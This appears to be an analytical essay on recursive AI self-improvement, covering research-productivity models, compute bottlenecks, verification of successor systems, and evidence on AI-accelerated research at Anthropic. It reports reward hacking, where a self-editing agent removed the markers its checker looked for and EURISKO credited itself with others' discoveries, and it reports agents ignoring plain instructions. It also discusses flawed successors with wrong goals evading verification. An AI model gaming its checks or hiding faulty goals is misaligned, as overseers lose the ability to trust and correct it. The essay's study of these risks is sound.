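Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to less than one. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder, not because of who works on them, so replacing people with AI won't bring back the easy discoveries.

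However, chips kept improving at roughly the same rate throughout that period because the industry spent far more on research. A self-improving AI would add to its own research workforce, since better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers. The question is whether that workforce would grow faster than the research gets harder.

Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The evidence from games is less damaging than it looks, because ratings are logarithmic and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Whether the gains count as linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale, which is the problem Chalmers raised.

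Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is stronger. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion has the same type of curve, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaching infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need far better evidence than anyone has offered. But he is disputing growth by several orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and AI that is clearly superhuman might be no further away than that.

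Early self-improving programs stalled. EURISKO, Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, designed the fleets with which he won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, but revising its own rules never led to sustained growth in ability. One rule it invented earned a very high rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' valuable discoveries. Lenat noticed and dealt with this, and he also discarded the program's poor results between runs, so the filtering was largely his work. He credited himself with more than half of the first victory.

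EURISKO stalled, as did other programs like it. Hall reported that such failures led many researchers to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy". They are good evidence that a program needs more than access to its own code to keep improving itself. They are weaker evidence about a human-level AI, because none of those programs could design AI nearly as well as a skilled person.

### Returns on reinvestment

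In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out. If the average is even slightly above one, the reaction grows. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the average was about 1.0006. Each gain in Chalmers's shrinking series causes half as much gain in the next generation, so the gains die out. A program like EURISKO can stall for years without showing whether a slightly better one would also stall.

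Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns might be high was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years, which suggests that extra brainpower continued to bring a net benefit. That counts against a sharp limit just below human level. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at designing minds, so it is weak evidence about how steeply returns to AI research fall.

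Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from the history of science in his 2017 essay. He expected self-improving AI to progress roughly linearly, as he thought science had. He argued that science already improves itself, because its results give scientists better tools. Yet although the number of scientists has grown exponentially, he thought that physics had advanced about as much in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. He attributed this to bottlenecks, such as the growing difficulty of sharing knowledge among more people.

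Yudkowsky has replied in several places that science has improved nearly everything about research except the researchers' brains. We can't infer from steady progress by brains of a fixed design what would happen if the brains improved as well. This difference is real, but it doesn't remove the bottlenecks. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, even improving brains will make only linear progress. We need some estimate of how quickly it rises.

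### The growth model and its estimates

Economists have a model for this, which researchers now apply to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, for example how much AI work a given computer can do, and let *E* be research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better, λ is how much extra effort helps at any one time, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort. Doubling cumulative research multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*, so at the threshold, *r* = 1, it exactly doubles efficiency.

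Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same computer can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1 month, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

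Progress can be fast even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 63 per cent as long as the last, and software improvement becomes infinite in the mathematical model in under three months. In reality, *r* would have to fall before then.

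Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The table gives central estimates that Eth and Davidson collected from the research group Epoch AI. The 90 per cent ranges come from the underlying paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The range for chess is calculated from the published standard error.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
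|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Among the estimated returns to software research, only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the most weight on chess, where developers test and record every proposed change, and the estimate is just below 1. Each of the other estimates rests on a single average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. The return for the whole American economy is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns in software do seem unusually high. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation,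 uses a default return of 1.25 for software.

Eth and Davidson allowed for improvements these figures exclude, such as entirely new abilities, and reached a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of computing power was growing.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

If better software depends on ever larger experiments, a builder with a fixed number of computers will run short of evidence no matter how many researchers it can simulate. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for computing power. A careful researcher may learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a careless one learns from ten. But if researchers have to test every idea at full scale, extra thinking soon stops helping.

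Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power substitutes for researchers, using spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If it is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for inputs that have to be used together. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, well into the range where a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible.

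Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, instead of raw computing power. Each of those experiments now takes more computing power, because the leading models have grown so much. Counted this way, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also rough. For instance, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training.

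In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) considered a middle case, in which more thinking always helps but helps less when computing power stays fixed. Using figures from OpenAI, they estimated yearly growth on a logarithmic scale at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing spending and 0.85 for staff. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so total inputs grew by about (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a return of about 0.96. When AI takes over the research, only the third of inputs that comes from thinking grows, which cuts the return to about 0.32. The same correction also brings all their other estimates below 1.

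Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives reasons both to raise and to lower the figure. Its author now thinks that software efficiency has been improving about tenfold a year, not threefold. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, that would roughly double the result, to about 0.67 after the correction. But much of the improvement may have come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. In one set of experiments, the modern type of network needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older type at a small scale, but 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Crediting all of that growth to researchers would overestimate what they can do without more computers. The author expects the bottleneck to be strong, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year, the same gain that Situational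 Awareness forecast.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A builder could also shorten its training runs, for example by using a 30-fold gain in efficiency to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. However, OpenAI researchers have reported that many ideas look good at a small scale and then fail at a large one, so a builder that runs fewer large experiments is more likely to choose a design that doesn't work.

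Progress can be fast even when a bottleneck limits its speed. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard formula in which thinking and computing power are moderately poor substitutes for each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit ten years of progress into four months.

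### The parts of research that AI can't speed up

A similar limit applies when AI can do only some of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up of a process when part of it stays as slow as before:

greatest speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the slow part takes)

Thorstad describes a process in which nine tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. The whole process can then become at most ten times faster, even if the nine tenths take no time. If people still have to do one tenth of AI research, doubling the number of AIs doing the rest will eventually make almost no difference to its speed.

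The slow part may shrink, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI software. It makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks can't easily substitute for one another, so cheaper AI researchers alone can speed up research only to a limit, as in Amdahl's law. Widening the range of tasks AI can do raises that limit. The model therefore supports the defender if AI progress is general, and the objector if progress mostly means doing the same tasks at lower cost.

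Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect uneven abilities to produce "growth spurts". If a training system has two components and AI can improve only one, progress may accelerate until nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the other. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

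Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the whole loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9 per cent a point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half. But they found that the figure had been rising, and they didn't rule out that it would soon reach 15 per cent. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and AI companies' internal evidence has since supplemented those reports.

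The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this kind of progress "lossy self-improvement". Models become central to building their successors, but friction reduces every gain, for example when many agents duplicate one another's work or wait for scarce computing power. Such losses can keep a loop below the threshold, but each generation can still be better than the last.

### Undetected failures

The growth models measure improvements that people found, tested and kept. They have no term for the errors a builder makes when it accepts a successor it should have rejected, and these errors also compound over many generations.

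Suppose half of a builder's attempts at a successor fail, because the result is no better or has the wrong goal. The builder tests every attempt, throws away the failures it catches and tries again. If it catches 90 per cent of failures, then out of 100 attempts it accepts 50 good successors and 5 bad ones. Each accepted successor therefore has a 50/55, or about 91 per cent, chance of being good, but the chance of getting through 20 generations without accepting a failure is (50/55)²⁰, or about 15 per cent. If the builder catches 99 per cent of failures, that chance rises to about 82 per cent.

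The builder is equally bad at making successors in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the verifier. Catching more failures requires only slightly more attempts, since 20 generations take about 40 attempts with the better verifier and 36 with the worse one. A human-level builder that often fails could therefore be reliable with a good enough verifier.

The success rate may fall below one half if good ideas get harder to find. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the builder has to screen out nine failures for every success. Catching 99 per cent of failures then gives only about an 18 per cent chance of 20 generations without an undetected failure. The builder has to catch 99.9 per cent to bring that chance back to about 84 per cent.

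The damage from an undetected failure depends on its type. If the successor is merely no better than its builder, the chain loses one generation's improvement. With the 90 per cent verifier, about 18 of the 20 successors will on average be real improvements. At 10 per cent each, they still multiply ability by about 5.7, compared with 6.7 if all 20 were improvements.

A wrong goal is harder to correct, because the faulty successor becomes the next builder and may test its own successors against that goal. People outside the chain can help if they keep checking. If they find and repair half of any inherited faults in every generation, the twentieth system built using the 90 per cent verifier has about an 85 per cent chance of being sound, instead of 15 per cent. But this only works if people can still recognise faults in systems much more capable than themselves.

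These figures assume that mistakes in different generations are independent. If the same blind spot determined the outcome in every generation, the 20 successors would all be good or all be bad. The chance of no undetected failure would rise from 15 to 91 per cent, but in the other 9 per cent of cases every generation would have failed. Real chains probably fall somewhere in between, since each builder is likely to inherit some of its predecessor's blind spots and add its own.

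The catch rate is also unlikely to stay the same. If the earlier builder that succeeds half the time starts by catching 99 per cent of failures, but its catch rate falls by one percentage point each generation because its successors get harder to assess, its chance of 20 generations without an undetected failure is about 14 per cent. That is slightly worse than if it had caught 90 per cent throughout. If it instead starts at 90 per cent but halves the share of failures it misses each generation, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, its chance is about 82 per cent and stays there however many generations follow. At a constant 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 37 per cent after 100 generations.

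The halving case uses the same numbers as Chalmers's shrinking gains, because 1 divided by 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on is about 0.82. Ability can keep growing only if the gains don't shrink too fast, while a long chain can stay reliable only if the share of missed failures keeps shrinking.

If each generation gains 5 per cent instead of 10, a chain needs about 39 generations to reach the same level, which gives it nearly twice as many chances to make a mistake. The smaller steps therefore make the whole chain safer only if they cut the share of missed failures by more than about half.

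The reply that each gain makes the next one easier answers the objection only if the builder's ability to check improves along with its ability to build. A better builder will probably be a better checker too, since it understands more about how designs go wrong, but it also has a more capable successor to check. If these effects cancel, the share of failures it misses stays constant, which may be good enough for 20 generations but not for 100.

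Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will speed up research most where verifying results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as choosing a new type of network. Goals are among the hardest things to check. If AI systems improve fastest where checking is easy, they could become much better at building successors while hardly improving at checking those successors' goals.

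## What AI systems have done so far towards building better ones

The record up to late 2026 largely fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that AI speeds up research most where results are easy to check. AI systems rewrote programs, tuned training runs and raised benchmark scores, tasks whose results a computer can measure. They did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what was worth trying. Most work inside AI companies falls between these two cases, because people and models do it together and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

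### Systems that improve a program against a fixed score

A coding agent has two parts: a language model, and an ordinary program around it that supplies instructions, tools and a working routine. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite the second part. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a repeating cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code.
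3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best ones, because a change that helps little now may make a better one possible later. Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. On SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

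So a program can find a better version of itself, but this system did so by getting more out of the same language model, not by building a better model. The designers also chose the tests and fixed the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. In a separate experiment, they rewarded agents that stopped falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for. The designers found this by reading the agent's code, which is possible with a short program but not with a neural network's billions of numbers.

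*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools in the middle of a repair job. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they improve themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can't do. These systems still need a test that they can't edit. If an agent could rewrite its own test, the easiest way to raise its score would be to lower the standard. Something similar happened in EURISKO, where one rule earned a high rating by being credited with other rules' discoveries.

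The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the same approach to training. In 2026 he left an agent to experiment with the program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by 11 per cent. A success rate of 3 per cent is no obstacle when each attempt takes little compute and the agent can measure which changes help. Such a low rate would be a serious problem if every attempt were a full-sized training run, and some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

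Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents more freedom by letting them come up with their own methods for weak-to-strong training, but these agents also had a set score to improve. All these systems ran by themselves once someone had decided what would count as better. They are good evidence that AI can do task (a), finding a better design, at least for small improvements. They provide little evidence about task (b), because the designers had already done the hard part of it by deciding how to measure improvement.

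### Code, speed and productivity inside AI companies

AI generates about half of the new code at Google. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it merged about eight times as much code into its software as before. It also gives its models the fixed task of making a training program run faster, and the speed-up they achieve has risen from about 3 times to 52 times.

The 52-fold speedup is the easier figure to interpret, because a computer can time the program. Its importance still depends on how slow the original program was and how much of the project's time it took. If the program took only 2 per cent of that time, making it 52 times faster saves the project less than 2 per cent.

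The eightfold figure started an argument. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to work out what it implies for the speed of research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that every result needs both in fixed proportions. Then even if code took no time, they could produce only twice as many results, using twice as much code. These assumptions can't explain an eightfold increase. One possibility is that quicker coding replaces some of the other work, because people test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Another is that much of the extra code has little value.

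If code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else might produce about √8, or 2.8, times as much research. If most of the code is disposable, the gain could be close to zero. Kwa's modelling is his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Employee surveys don't settle how much AI models raise productivity at AI companies. In a survey Anthropic published, employees estimated the productivity gain from its Claude Mythos model at about fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR concluded that the evidence in the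 report did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

METR had a particular reason to distrust such answers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had cut the time they needed by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent. The tools of early 2025 are long obsolete, so the slowdown is no guide to current models. The misjudgement is more worrying, because better models don't make people better at timing themselves.

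Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI, because people may use it for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in another survey. For example, if an AI makes 20 charts in an hour that would have taken a researcher 16 hours by hand, she has worked 16 times as fast. But if she needed only two of them, which would have taken her about an hour and a half, she has saved about half an hour.

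Outside estimates for early 2026 were far lower than the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what the team could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself.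 The team also held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project came to share this view, though they still disagreed about parts of it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this number might be lower because the index understated Anthropic's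 earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Unreleased models matter a good deal here because, as thezvi points out, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

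METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about two thirds faster than it would otherwise be. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which removes one obvious alternative explanation, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

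AI helps mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". So the doubling is evidence about people and AI building a successor together, not about AI building one alone.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls on the company's messaging system. Users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by as much. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the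 rest, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that even researchers who saw everything were unsure how to interpret much of it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

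That is a sensible reason, and it leaves the rest of us relying on METR's judgement. METR accepts donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, and that METR itself pointed out it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

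Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was therefore accurate about the estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. METR criticised the public report, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

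The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

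METR noted that its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating further tasks speeds things up more. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if the gains are limited to tasks with checkable results. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, explain this last caveat by contrasting work that a computer or a model can grade with "messy" work that is harder to define.

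The messy work includes much of what a builder has to do to judge a successor. METR, for example, had nearly full access, eleven weeks and only one company to study, yet its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from almost none to almost threefold, depending on how it did the analysis. Everyone agreed that the new models were better than the old ones, but it was hard to tell how much better, and at what. The index doesn't measure whether the new models have the goals that Anthropic intended, so the result isn't evidence about task (c).

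### Another explanation for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a different account of the doubling. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training models at scale to reason through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this second jump should need a new explanation. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, so the industry as a whole didn't reach four times its old pace, and Anthropic may simply have made the same jump later.

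This is a good argument about how the acceleration began, and METR's view of late 2025 is similar. It is less convincing about October 2026. A new training method brings its biggest gains early, so the pace might well have fallen back after a year if AI assistance hadn't taken over some of the work. In that case, the pace would have stayed doubled while its causes changed. But the public scores are also consistent with a training method that simply kept working, and the evidence that might settle the question is in the part that Anthropic redacted.

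More data will help show why Anthropic's pace has increased. If reasoning training explains the whole increase, the pace should stay near its new level or decline. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise further as the models improve, unless something else holds it back.

### Research without a score

In August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues, a team based mainly at Princeton, tested AI agents on research that gives no signal of whether an idea is working. They called the method a shadow evaluation. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to an agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. Because the human results were unpublished, the agents couldn't have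 learned them in training or looked them up.

The authors clearly rejected both papers. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both runs finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent, even though the agents could see their spending and were encouraged to use the whole budget. They also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be.

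One failure is especially relevant to the self-improvement objection. The agents could call on AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their results and carried on. So the AI could recognise much of what was wrong with a finished piece of work, which is part of task (b), but didn't use that knowledge to find something better. Its early judgements were worse. An agent that abandons a promising idea after a bad test makes the opposite mistake to a builder that accepts a bad successor. The usual remedy of trying more candidates doesn't help if the agent keeps throwing away the good ones.

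Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could satisfy reviewers like these half the time, two papers in a row would still fail a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and his colleagues also acknowledge that members of their team are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. They recruited collaborators who don't all share that view, and report where members of the team disagreed. For instance, some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they got stuck on an early idea and couldn't make use of criticism.

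Another objection, from a reader of the article, is that the test measures the program around the model as well as the model. A better program could make an agent budget its time, decide when to stop exploring and call in reviewers. This objection seems right, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by changing only that program. Agents probably won't go on leaving half their budget unspent for long. Poor judgement about which ideas deserve a proper test may be harder to fix by changing the program.

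The results also predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, and the team plans to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer ones. For now, the evaluation is the closest thing to a test of a builder working alone without a score to follow, although people supplied the questions and the agents had to produce a paper, not a working successor. The self-editing agents and Karpathy's training experiment also ran without people, but they had a score to follow. People directed the work covered by the company figures and METR's assessment.

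Data from inside other companies are consistent with the shadow evaluations. Researchers often describe a model's ability by its task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR's best-known chart shows this horizon growing exponentially on benchmarks. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the horizon is far shorter in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had predicted by extending the METR chart. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are the ones a computer can mark.

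Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published enough detail. Anthropic may therefore be ahead of other companies on messy work. METR's assessment doesn't show whether it is, since it measured progress on well-specified tasks.

### What researchers expect

Forecast timelines became much shorter after METR's report. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Its forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended a graph of Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with almost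 complete automation plausible by the end of that year. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and Todd's graph also comes from Anthropic. If that acceleration was mostly a late gain from reasoning training, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. However, people who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

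In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers the report only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. For that, each link in a loop has to be strong enough: better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more progress without a matching increase in computing power, and the progress has to yield better models.

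Davidson changed his mind most about the first link, because a moderate rise in scores seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. On the second link, he argues that labour has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. This would rule out the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The inference assumes that Anthropic's experiments did not receive a faster-growing supply of computing power, but METR's public finding is about training. Davidson also accepts that a shortage could start to matter later, and that some improvements may appear only at ever larger scales.

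METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Normal Tech's contributors think the agents' poor performance on open-ended research is a bottleneck. They expect quick progress on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that it will lead to general self-improvement, and they admit that nobody yet knows whether open-ended research is necessary. If a company can get to superhuman AI by improving one measurable thing after another, with people choosing what to measure, the agents' poor judgement may not delay it much. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast even if it never accelerated after that, and he doesn't think the world could handle that pace.
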